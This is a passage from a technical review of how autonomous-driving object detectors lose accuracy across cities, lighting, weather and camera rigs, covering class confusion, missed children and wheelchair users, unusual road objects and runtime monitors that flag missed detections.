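Merging classes closes nearly the whole gap between African and European buses. The model had outlined African buses about as well as European ones but misclassified them. The score for European buses also rose, from 0.43 to 0.54, partly because the model tends to mistake half-hidden buses for cars regardless of location.

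Confusion explains much less of the other gaps. Merging closes 45% of the gap for motorcycles and 29% of the gaps for trucks and riders. The rest must come from objects that the model missed or traced badly. No model in the study had trained on African images, so we can't tell how much of that remainder is transfer loss rather than the African images being harder.

Nair and colleagues attribute a larger share of the variation to confusion, partly because they divide the standard deviation of the six continental scores by the mean. For trucks, this ratio fell by 38% after merging. But merging also raised the mean, which lowers the ratio even if the continents stay as far apart as before. The standard deviation alone fell by about 30%. Their conclusion that geographic bias comes largely from classification errors is well supported for buses but less so for the other classes.

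The African scores come from 154 images. If the 80 buses are independent observations, their average score of 0.17 has a 95% margin of error of at most about 0.08 either way, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.26. With only 24 bicycles, the margin could be as wide as 0.2, so Africa's higher bicycle score is very weak evidence of better detection there.

The results from Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors, are a more serious complication. It scored 0.36 on African buses and 0.30 on European ones before any merging. Merging raised those scores to 0.61 and 0.43 and increased the variation between continents by 32%. African buses scored worse than European ones overall with Swin-L but not with Faster R-CNN. In both models, though, misnaming lowered the score more for African buses than for European ones (by 0.35 against 0.11 for Swin-L, and 0.25 against 0.13 for Faster R-CNN). This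 narrower finding is safer to rely on, but it comes from a single training set, and models trained on American streets might confuse different classes.

### When a coarser class is enough

Nair and colleagues suggest coarser classes, such as "four-wheeler" for cars, buses and trucks, for anyone who has to use a European model elsewhere without retraining it. This takes little work, because software can rename the outputs of an existing detector. It may also keep some objects from falling below the confidence threshold. If a detector gives a minibus 0.45 for "car" and 0.40 for "bus", a vehicle with a threshold of 0.5 discards both detections. If the scores are probabilities that can be added, "four-wheeler" gets 0.85 and the vehicle keeps the detection.

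A vehicle mainly needs an obstacle's position, size and speed to brake for it or keep its distance from the traffic ahead, so a coarse class is probably enough for those decisions. Other decisions depend on the distinctions lost when classes are merged. Drivers in the United States must generally stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, and a planner given only the label "four-wheeler" might overtake the bus while children cross in front of it. Even "bus" is too coarse, since the rule doesn't apply to a city bus at a stop. Predicting movement can also require the finer class. A motorcycle can pull away much faster than the bicycle it resembles, and a minibus taxi may stop suddenly to let passengers out into the road.

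A high score on merged classes supports claims about emergency braking better than claims about obeying traffic law. It would help if evaluations reported both merged and separate scores for each class. If buses score badly on both, the detector can't find them, so relabeling its output won't help.

### Children and adults

The small variation for "person" in the Vistas results is an average over everyone on the street, so it could hide large differences between groups. It probably does for children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) reported clearly worse detection of children.

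*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest test by age, sex and skin tone. They ran eight detectors, four for many kinds of object and four specialised for pedestrians, on 8,311 images from four sets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. Two annotators independently judged from appearance whether each pedestrian was male or female and a child or an adult, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. Skin-tone labels already existed for BDD100K, the only one of these sets with enough dark-skinned pedestrians. The annotators considered only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, and a detection counted if its IoU was above 0.5.

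| Group | People labelled | Miss rate, average of eight detectors | Miss rate, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.8% | 5.2% |
| Children | 591 | 43.9% | 26.1% |
| Men and boys | 8,805 | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Women and girls | 7,265 | 21.5% | 4.1% |
| Light skin | 2,724 | 30.2% | 5.9% |
| Dark skin | 789 | 29.7% | 3.3% |

The detectors missed children more often than adults, by 20 percentage points on average. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set, so it doesn't depend on one unlucky sample. A better detector doesn't remove the gap. Faster R-CNN missed far fewer people of every kind, but it was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, while PRNet, the weakest detector, was only 1.4 times as likely.

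Li and colleagues think size may be the reason, since children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have smaller boxes. A 1.1-metre child 20 metres away appears about as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult 31 metres away. Comparing children and adults with boxes of equal height would test this explanation. Even if it is correct, the risk to the child remains, because the child is 11 metres closer to the car than the adult who is equally hard to see.

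Children made up only 3% of the people labelled by age, so they barely affect the overall miss rate. At the average rates above, the detector would miss about 24% of pedestrians on a street where 3% are children, and 34% on a street outside a school where half are. Its score would not carry over between two streets in the same city, even though its miss rates for adults and for children were the same on both.

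The difference in miss rate between men and women was 0.1 points by day and 3.4 points at night. All eight detectors missed women more often at night, and the difference was significant for six. The gap for children also widened at night, to 25 points, but the published percentages imply that the night images contained only 71 children.

The skin-tone results are less clear. On average, detectors missed light-skinned and dark-skinned people at nearly the same rate, and the individual detectors that did show a significant difference missed light-skinned people more often. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study of simulated scenes in difficult weather, found that both skin tone and body size affected detection, depending on who else was in the scene. Real photographs are better evidence about real people, but the ones used for the skin-tone results show only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians,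 all from one American dataset, so they can't establish how a detector would perform in Lagos.

The choice of detector mattered far more on those American images. The four general detectors missed between 3% and 8% of the people labelled by skin tone, while the four pedestrian specialists missed between 43% and 65%. Poor transfer is a plausible cause, because the public versions of at least three of the specialists were trained on CityPersons, a German dataset. Darkness can't fully explain the specialists' misses, since they also missed at least 37% by day.

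### Posture and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, looked for differences in how people stand and what hides them, using a much larger sample of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Annotators had already marked 17 joints on each person, such as knees and elbows, and recorded whether each joint was visible. The researchers' software used these marks to work out whether the legs were together or apart and whether either arm was bent. Existing labels gave the direction the person faced.

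At a confidence threshold of 0.25, eight detectors missed an average of 22.5% of pedestrians. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together, who are often standing still, than for people with their legs apart or knees bent. Pedestrians seen from the side, as people crossing the road usually are, had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than those facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than those facing away.

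Hidden legs had the largest effect on the miss rate, which rose by 21 points on average when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, compared with 12 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 points for an eye, an ear or the nose. A hidden ankle often means that a parked car covers half the body, so the increase may not be due to the ankle itself. Still, the result suggests that a detector will miss more people in a city with cars parked along every kerb.

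Khoshkdahan and colleagues also tested whether the posture gaps were caused by people appearing small in the image, by repeating the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall. Every gap kept its direction, and most hardly changed in size.

Differences in posture between cities should matter less than differences in age. If a detector misses 20% of walking people and 27% of standing ones, its overall miss rate would be 22.8% in a city where 40% of people are standing and 24.9% in one where 70% are. Training can also narrow the gap. Further training on German street scenes cut the gap between the two leg positions from 12.6 points to 6.8 for YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, at a strict confidence threshold of 0.75.

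### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

About 1% of the world's population uses a wheelchair. If wheelchair users made up the same share of pedestrians in a test set and the detector missed every one, its recall for pedestrians would fall by only about one percentage point. The labels in common driving datasets also hide the problem. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) points out that KITTI, Waymo and Cityscapes, for example, don't separate people with mobility aids from other pedestrians.

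Researchers recorded a dataset in a car park in Montréal, with more than 28,000 labelled images and nine classes of pedestrian, and trained seven detectors on it. The best detector overall, YOLOX, reached an average precision (AP) of 72.2 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without aids and only 8.8 for people with canes. A wheelchair has a large and distinctive shape, but a cane covers only a few pixels, and the detectors often mistook people with canes for pedestrians without aids.

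As with African buses, in many of those errors the detector assigns the wrong class label. A vehicle that brakes for a "pedestrian" will brake for someone with a cane labeled that way, but it may still predict that the person will cross at ordinary walking speed.

The high wheelchair score is weak evidence of how well detectors find wheelchair users in traffic. The camera stood on a four-metre pole, the people were graduate students acting out scenes with three wheelchairs, and frames from one of the videos were in both the training and test sets. The detectors had also trained on wheelchair users as a class, unlike detectors with a single "pedestrian" class. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested a later step, identifying the type of wheelchair in a picture so that a vehicle can accommodate the user.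 Their models did well on clear images and worse on strongly blurred ones. Neither study measures how often a car's camera misses a wheelchair user in ordinary traffic, which a safety claim would need.

### Objects that are not on the list

A conventional detector can only assign objects to the classes it was trained on, so a dog or a fallen ladder poses the same problem as the auto-rickshaw does for a detector trained on the Cityscapes classes. Benchmarks don't count a missed dog or ladder as an error unless annotators labelled it.

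A detector can even score higher by ignoring such objects. Suppose it draws 95 pedestrian boxes, 90 of them correct, on a stretch of road that also has 20 dogs. If it ignores the dogs, its precision is 95%. If it boxes every dog as a pedestrian, the vehicle will at least slow down for them, but the 20 extra boxes count as false and precision drops to 78%.

Unlisted classes can also interfere with adaptation methods that make a detector's internal features similar in both cities. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that if these methods ignore class, they can make the detector worse when the two cities have different mixes of classes.

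*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides a test set for measuring how well detectors perform on unusual objects. It contains 1,500 scenes and 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. Each object blocks the vehicle's path or is about to, and is either outside the usual classes or an unusual example of one of them. More than 90% of the objects are outside the usual classes.

Most of the scenes in CODA came from ONCE, a Chinese collection of about a million. CODA first searched it using lidar, which detects solid objects of any class. Software grouped the points above the ground into separate objects and located each one in the camera image. It discarded groups that lay on background such as buildings and vegetation, then those that an existing detector recognised as common objects. People examined the remaining scenes, about a tenth of the total, and kept 1,057. The other 443 scenes came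 from KITTI and nuScenes, which already had labels for some uncommon objects.

The best standard detector trained on large driving datasets reached only 12.8% mean average recall, which averages recall over several overlap thresholds. An "open-world" detector, designed to mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown", did somewhat better but still failed to find the new objects reliably.

The search removed common objects that a detector had found easily, so the remaining cars and cyclists were hard by design. The 12.8% therefore does not estimate how often a vehicle detects what is in front of it. Traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment make up most of the objects, while some classes have only a few examples, so detection rates for dogs and cones may differ greatly. The detectors date from 2022 or earlier, but the problem with the class list remains, because even a perfect detector cannot report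 a ladder if its only classes are cars and pedestrians.

About one ONCE scene in a thousand made it into the set, though the true rate of such scenes is probably higher because the software will have missed some. At one in a thousand, 10,000 frames chosen at random would contain about ten such scenes, far too few to measure recall for any one kind of object.

### Detectors that accept any class name

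Open-vocabulary detectors have no fixed list of classes. The user types in class names, and the detector compares each region of the image with each name. It can do this because part of it has learned from captioned pictures to represent an image and a matching description by similar lists of numbers. To look for ladders, an engineer adds the word "ladder" without retraining the detector.

These detectors now do well on general photographs. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports an AP of 50.0 on COCO without training on COCO's labels, and 41.8 on the rare classes of LVIS, a dataset with many more classes. The LVIS result is more relevant to unusual road objects, but most photographs in such datasets don't show a small object far down a road.

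Tests of open-vocabulary detectors on driving data measure a narrower ability than the name suggests. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) follows the usual procedure for Waymo data, in which the detector trains without any human labels and then has to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, which every ordinary driving detector already covers. The test also accepts boxes at an IoU of 0.4, whereas Waymo's own benchmark requires 0.7 for vehicles, so the scores aren't comparable with those of conventional detectors. For nuScenes, the comparison uses methods trained on the dataset's human-drawn boxes with the class names removed. This isolates the step of naming an object, but the boxes also help the detectors learn to find objects, and they wouldn't have that help in an unlabelled city. A high score on either test would show that a detector can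 recognise familiar road users without class labels, but not that it can find a less familiar object such as a ladder.

Detectors may well struggle most with naming objects in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), Tsourveloudis tested five open-vocabulary detectors on 3,592 aerial images with 80 classes. The best had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 27.6%. Cutting the list of names from 80 to an average of 3.2 improved results fifteenfold, while adding synonyms made no meaningful difference. Street scenes look much more like ordinary photographs than aerial images do, so performance should drop less on them. But the pattern resembles the one for African buses, where a model found the object but picked the wrong name from a list of similar ones.

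Adding names to the detector's list lets it label rare objects such as ladders, but also gives it more ways to mislabel a pedestrian. To measure both effects, a test on driving video would have to use the full list that the vehicle will use on the road, and score ordinary road users and rare objects from the same run.

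## The effect of darkness, weather, roads and camera position

Detectors also miss objects from familiar classes when the image contains too little information about them. Darkness, bad weather, rough roads and a change of camera can cause this, and these conditions are far more common in some cities than in others. A difference in detector performance between two cities may therefore be due to their weather or to the cars used to film them.

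### How each condition removes information

In low light, the main problem is noise. Light reaches a camera pixel as individual photons, and their number varies randomly by about its square root. By day a pixel might collect 10,000 photons, give or take 100. A coat 5% darker than the road behind it differs from the road by 500 photons, five times the noise. If the pixel collects only 100 photons at night, the difference is 5 photons and the noise is 10. Averaging over many pixels can still reveal a nearby pedestrian, but a distant one covers too few. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Oncoming headlights cause the opposite problem, too much light, which overloads the pixels around them and hides whatever is there.

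Fog scatters light, which whitens the image and blurs the edges of objects. Contrast falls exponentially with distance:

contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−3d/V)

The visibility V is the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast. With a visibility of 150 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. Dust in the air has a similar effect.

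Falling rain leaves streaks in the image, and wet roads reflect lights. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) describes rain at night as the hardest of the common test conditions because it combines both problems with low light. A drop on the lens can be worse than a streak because it blurs the same part of every frame until it moves.

Snow covers objects as well as the kerbs and lane markings that show where the road ends. In *First qualitative observations on deep learning vision model YOLO and DETR* (2023), a small test on Austrian roads, detectors found no traffic signs, partly because of snow and ice and partly because the signs looked unfamiliar. They also falsely detected a ship and a kite, and classified a snowy house as a truck.

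Unpaved roads have no kerbs or markings, and they shake the camera. In the Austrian test, car detection weakened whenever the phone used as a camera tilted. There is little other evidence on unpaved roads. BDD100K, for example, has scene labels for city streets, highways, residential areas, car parks, petrol stations and tunnels, but none for unpaved roads.

### Scores by hour and weather on BDD100K

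In *Benchmarking Established and Recent Object Detectors for Road Scene Detection*, Bernotas (2026) trained five detectors on 60,000 BDD100K images taken at all hours and in all weather, and tested them on another 10,000. The table gives mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | Day | Night | Clear | Overcast | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 0.314 | 0.268 | 0.288 | 0.311 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
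| YOLOv12s | 0.295 | 0.270 | 0.279 | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| YOLOv8s | 0.293 | 0.269 | 0.276 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.260 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.188 | 0.193 | 0.200 | 0.179 |
| RetinaNet | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.114 | 0.102 |
| Test images | 5,258 | 3,929 | 5,346 | 1,239 | 738 | 769 |

All five detectors did worse at night, unlike the image classifier that scored slightly higher outside daytime. RT-DETR-L, the best detector overall, dropped the most, by 4.6 points.

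The weather columns are harder to interpret. Four of the five detectors scored higher in rain than in clear weather, although rain surely doesn't make objects easier to see. A likely explanation is that many of the "clear" images were taken at night, when annotators can hardly judge the clouds, and that darkness lowered the clear-weather score. Comparing rain with clear weather separately by day and by night would test this.

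Differences in which classes appear can also distort these scores. The whole test set contains only 15 trains, and RT-DETR-L has an AP of 0.006 for them. Its mAP is 0.299 over all ten classes but 0.332 without trains. COCO's scoring software leaves out any class with no labelled objects, so a group of images without trains would gain about 3 points even if the model detected the other classes no better. This may partly explain why RT-DETR-L scored 0.421 in tunnels, although with only 27 tunnel images chance could also explain it. The fog score is even less reliable, since it comes from 13 images.

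Road type made a clearer difference. RT-DETR-L scored 0.341 in residential areas, 0.300 on city streets and 0.273 on highways. Each road type had more than 1,000 images.

These detectors were trained on many night images, so their night scores mostly reflect how hard night scenes are. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of leaving night images out of training. Xu trained versions of a small detector, YOLOv5s, on 40,000 BDD100K images, varying the share taken at night, and tested every version on night images only. The version trained only on daytime images had an mAP of 31.8 at an IoU of 0.5, and the version trained on half day and half night images had 45.5. If the half-and-half version stands in for a locally trained detector, the transfer loss from day to night is 13.7 points.

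Replacing 5,000 of the daytime images with night ones raised the score to 41.9, recovering almost three-quarters of that loss. Xu also used a neural network to redraw daytime images as night scenes, keeping the original labels. This raised the daytime version's score from 31.8 to 37.9, but added only 0.2 points when half the training images were real night scenes.

### Daytime detectors at night, in rain and in fog

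A widely used benchmark trains detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tests them in four other conditions. *RT-SDGOD* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to detectors fast enough for use in a vehicle. Without special training, RF-DETR-L did best. *GIFT* (2026) reports higher scores with a much larger image network, which processes about five images per second on a desktop graphics card. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

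| Test condition | Images | RF-DETR-L, mAP | RF-DETR-L, miss rate | GIFT, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | real | 68.6 | 8.6% | 76.0 |
| Clear night | real | 56.4 | 11.9% | 63.3 |
| Rain at dusk | rendered | 52.6 | 16.9% | 65.9 |
| Fog by day | real and synthetic | 48.2 | 28.6% | 58.3 |
| Rain at night | synthetic | 33.5 | 26.7% | 49.9 |

The better detector lost about as much at night as the faster one, 12.7 points against 12.2, but much less in rain at dusk, 10.1 points against 16.0. Most of its performance comes from DINOv2, an image network trained in advance on a very large collection of pictures. The detector already averaged 54.1 over the four difficult conditions when that network was frozen and training changed only the part that draws boxes. GIFT's method, which adjusts the network's weights while largely preserving the relations between them, raised the average to 59.4.

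The worst condition depends on whether it is judged by mAP or miss rate. Rain at night has by far the lowest mAP, but RF-DETR-L missed slightly more objects in fog, so fog may be more dangerous for a vehicle that must not overlook anyone.

Darkness and fog also seem to cause a different kind of error from the one behind the African bus results. Zhang, Gao and colleagues gradually degraded clear daytime images and found that missed objects increased steadily, while confusion between classes hardly rose. They also found that covering the parts of each object that the detector relied on most sharply reduced its confidence, while covering a random area of similar size made almost no difference. A detector that recognises a car mainly by one small detail will miss the car when fog hides that detail.

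One remedy is to train several parts of the detector on the same object and penalise them for using the same evidence. This cut the miss rate from 28.6% to 24.5% in fog and from 26.7% to 21.6% in rain at night, without slowing the detector down.

According to *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026), both sets of rain images were made by adding synthetic rain to BDD100K scenes. The foggy images come from other collections, including Cityscapes scenes with synthetic fog, so the fog result also reflects a change of country and camera. Only the night result comes entirely from real images of the condition being tested.

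RF-DETR-L scored 81.3 for cars in rain at dusk and 68.2 in fog. Its score for trucks also fell, from 64.6 to 40.0, but its score for riders rose from 32.3 to 49.2. Fog is unlikely to make riders easier to see, so differences between the collections probably affect the scores too.

### Snow and low light in Almaty

Tests in real bad weather outside the countries usually studied are rare. Alimov and Meiramkhanov (2024), in *Domain Generalization in Autonomous Driving*, filmed streets in Almaty, Kazakhstan, with a dashcam and labelled 1,844 frames to create the ROAD-Almaty dataset. They tested three existing detectors without retraining them. At an IoU of 0.5, the average F1 score was 0.672 for RT-DETR, 0.526 for YOLO-NAS and 0.458 for YOLOv8s.

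The paper's abstract reports significant declines in heavy snow and low light, but the published scores don't support this. The paper reports scores by video sequence, not by condition, and it lists the weather in the recordings as clear, rainy, foggy and cloudy, with no mention of snow. Each detector's scores on the first and fourth sequences are also identical to three decimal places, as are its scores on the second and fifth, so the five sequences provide only three distinct sets of results. At ten frames per second, the whole dataset is about three minutes of driving.

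RT-DETR did best in every sequence, so the ranking of the detectors may well be right. But the study has no comparable footage from a city like those in the training data, so it can't show how much of the difficulty is due to Almaty, to its weather or to the camera.

Bernotas's test set includes 769 real snow images from BDD100K, on which the five detectors scored between 0.2 and 2.5 points below their overall results. They had trained on similar snow images, so a detector trained in a city without snow could lose much more. The single label "snowy" is also crude, since it covers both a light dusting and a buried car. *CF-YOLO* (2022) improves on this by grading 2,100 real snow images by how much of each object the snow covers.

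### What simulated weather can show

Real footage shows how detectors perform in actual weather, but traffic changes with the weather. For example, there may be fewer cyclists and more umbrellas on a rainy evening. A simulator can change the weather while keeping everything else the same.

In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to produce 2.5 million labelled frames in which weather, time of day and traffic density vary independently. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on clear-day frames had an mAP of 46.9 on clear days, 41.3 in rain, 37.3 at dawn and dusk, 21.0 in fog and 15.4 at night. They concluded that detectors rank in the same order and decline in a similar pattern on SHIFT and BDD100K.

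The decline at night was larger in the simulator than in real video. Faster R-CNN lost 67% of its score at night in the simulator. In the results that *GIFT* lists for the daytime benchmark, the same type of detector fell from 56.2 to 35.8 on real BDD100K nights, a loss of 36%. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different scoring and classes.

Sun, Segu and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, for models that label every pixel. With the standard method, the error at night was 65% in the simulator and 49% on real images from BDD100K. In rain it was 64% in the simulator but only 8% on BDD100K, and in fog it was 49% against 10%. The simulated rain and fog were evidently much harsher than the real weather in BDD100K, although that dataset has few foggy images. A simulator can help an engineer find which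 conditions cause trouble, but its scores shouldn't be used to support claims about the miss rate in a real city.

Artificial corruption takes even less work, because software adds noise, blur or a weather effect to existing photographs, usually at several strengths. The scene and labels stay the same, so any change in score must come from the corruption. *GIFT* reports such a test on Cityscapes with 15 corruptions at five strengths. The detector scored 62.7 on the original images and an average of 43.5 on the corrupted ones. It scored 58.2 with added fog, 39.8 with added snow and 23.2 with one common type of random noise.

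The fog effect lowered this detector's score by only 4.5 points, while the foggy images in the daytime benchmark lowered the score of a detector built with the same method by 17.7. Two tests of "fog" can therefore be very different. Artificial corruption also leaves out much of what happens on a real night or in real rain. Darkening a daytime photograph doesn't add lit headlights, and adding rain streaks doesn't add the reflections of headlights on the road.

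### Changing only the camera

*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the camera from that of the city by replaying identical simulated scenes through 14 camera layouts, or rigs. The vehicles carrying the rigs ranged from a sports car to a fire engine and a heavy lorry. Five of the rigs were variations on a base design with eight cameras, with changes to the cameras' number, positions, directions or field of view. The researchers trained four detectors that predict 3D boxes from several camera images, then tested each on rigs it hadn't been trained on.

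Three of the four detectors failed almost completely when the field of view moved outside the range they had trained on. This may be because the field of view changes how large objects appear. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, a 1.7-metre pedestrian 20 metres away is about 85 pixels tall through a 65-degree lens and 54 pixels tall through a 90-degree lens. A detector that judges distance by size and was trained on the narrower lens would place the second pedestrian 31 metres away, so its 3D box would be 11 metres too far back. Camera height can cause a similar error. On a flat road, doubling the camera's height doubles how far below the horizon a pedestrian's feet appear, so a detector trained on the lower camera might estimate half the true distance.

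Bader and colleagues also built a measure of the difference between two camera rigs, to predict which changes would reduce performance most. It ranked unseen pairs of rigs fairly well for three detectors (correlations of 0.72 to 0.80) but not for the fourth (0.10). They conclude that camera position matters most because it has the largest weight in their formula. But the weights multiply distances and angles, which have different units, so comparing their sizes is not very informative. Removing one term at a time is a fairer test. Removing the field of view lowered the correlation for two of the detectors from above 0.7 to 0.33, while removing position hardly affected them. For the third, position was the most important term.

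Training a detector on data from six rigs helped on average, but the detector still lost between 38% and 71% of its score on three new rigs.

The benchmark shows that a camera change can severely reduce a detector's accuracy even on the same streets, but the percentages may not apply to a single dashcam. A detector that draws 2D boxes doesn't have to estimate distance, so its accuracy should drop less. The four detectors also had average mAPs of only 0.09 to 0.16 even on their own camera rigs, and the simulation left out lens distortion.

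### When conditions look like a city effect

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.90 by day and 0.70 at night in each of two cities. In the test data, 20% of the labelled objects appear at night in the first city and 50% in the second.

First city: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86

Second city: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80

The detector's recall is 6 points lower in the second city, entirely because the cars there filmed at different times. On footage filmed at the same times, the detector works equally well in both cities.

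Standardisation removes this effect by giving both cities the same mix of conditions. If q is the share of objects assigned to each condition in the common mix, then

standardised recall = Σ (q × recall in that condition)

With 30% of objects at night, both cities score 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.84, and the false difference disappears.

Standardisation can also reveal a real difference. Suppose recall in the first city is actually 0.86 by day and 0.66 at night, 4 points lower than in the second city at both times. The first city's overall recall is still higher, at 0.82 against 0.80, even though the detector works worse there. If both cities are standardised to 30% of objects at night, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.84, which is the correct order.

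A common mix of day, night and weather is suitable for comparing cities, but an estimate of how many people a vehicle will miss in one city should use that city's own mix. Weighting results by condition works for recall because overall recall is a weighted average of recall in each condition. It doesn't work directly for AP, which depends on how the boxes from all conditions rank against one another.

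Standardisation fails when a condition is absent from one city's data. If a city has only daytime footage, and the detector's recall on it is 0.90, its recall at night could be anything from 0 to 1. If 30% of objects appear at night, the standardised recall could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.93. An evaluator can apply the night-time drop in recall measured in another city, but this assumes that the drop is the same in both. It is safer to limit the claim to daytime or to film at night. Very small groups cause nearly the same problem, as with BDD100K's 13 foggy images, which is one reason to set a quota for each condition before filming (stratified sampling).

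### Reflective clothing at night

Even when both cities have night footage, the street lighting and pedestrians' clothing may be very different. A physical test shows how much these can matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, rates cars on whether they brake automatically for pedestrians. Its standard dummies wear a black shirt and blue trousers.

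In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested how a pedestrian's clothing affects automatic braking at night. They drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing a track. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, similar to road workers' clothing. Light towers added 0, 10 or 20 lux; 20 lux is the level recommended for crossings in the United States. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much speed each car lost on average with its headlights on low beam, where 100% is a full stop.

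| Car | Added light | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
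| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy wearing reflective strips, which people wear so that drivers will see them. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for the dummy in black, so a test with only dark clothing would have made it look fairly safe around road workers. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's earlier night test, which used the standard dummies.

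More light didn't reliably help either. The Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or that the detection software may not handle the variation in how pedestrians look at night.

The test covered only three cars, and because it measured whole braking systems, it can't show whether the camera, another sensor or the braking software was at fault. The Subaru's results show that the problem is avoidable. For the other two cars, a city with many night-time road workers could be far more dangerous than one where most people wear dark coats, even with the same number of pedestrians and lighting. Standardisation can't correct for this difference if every test dummy wears the same outfit.

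## Whether alarms for missed objects still work in new places

A detector that misses more people in a new city would be less dangerous if a safety check warned the vehicle of each miss. The vehicle could then slow down, rely on another sensor or hand control to a driver. But most of the recent checks are also models trained on images of particular places, so moving to a new city can weaken the check and the detector at the same time.

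### What each kind of check reads

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts external checks on a model by whether they use the input image, the model's internal values, or its finished output.

Output checks usually apply a threshold to the detector's confidence scores, and may raise an alarm when the scores in a frame are low. They can do little about an object the detector missed completely, because that object has no box or score.

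The best threshold also changes with the images. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) tested a small person detector on COCO photographs, both clean and with 17 kinds of artificial damage such as noise, blur and compression. The threshold that best balanced recall against false boxes was about 0.27 on clean images and about 0.05 on pixelated ones. The study also trained a second network to estimate, from one unlabelled image, how recall and false boxes vary with the threshold. Choosing the threshold from that estimate raised the average F1 score from 0.641 to 0.660, close to the 0.662 from using the best threshold for each kind of damage. But the network had trained on the same kinds of damage, and the photographs were not driving video.

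Out-of-distribution detectors flag unfamiliar input by comparing a new image with the training images. One common method turns each image into a list of numbers, finds the fifth-closest training image, and uses the distance to it as an alarm score. This method needs no examples of the object detector's mistakes.

A miss predictor is a second network that learns from the detector's mistakes. Engineers run the finished detector on labelled images and mark each image by whether the detector missed an object. They then train the predictor to predict that mark from the detector's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute. On the road, the predictor takes the activations for each frame and outputs the probability that the detector has missed something. This output usually doesn't show which object was missed or where it was.

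Other checks look for inconsistent detections. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes one that compares detections between successive frames and between a pair of cameras. If a car disappears from the detections for a single frame, the detector probably missed it.

### Missed alarms, false alarms and AUROC

Researchers usually score a check frame by frame. The missed alarm rate is the share of frames with a detector error on which the check raises no alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of error-free frames on which it raises one. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

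AUROC, the area under the curve of errors caught against false alarms, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random frame with an error gets a higher alarm score than a random frame without one. For example, if three frames with errors score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two error-free frames score 0.5 and 0.2, the frame with an error scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. With the threshold at 0.4, the check misses one of the three errors and raises a false alarm on one of the two error-free frames. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the check tends to score error-free frames higher.

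An alarm for missed objects can be nearly useless on the road even with an AUROC of 0.7. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) predicts misses from a lidar detector's activations over several successive frames of nuScenes. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, which happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames. TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, but catching 95% of the errors meant false alarms on 75.9% of the frames without an error.

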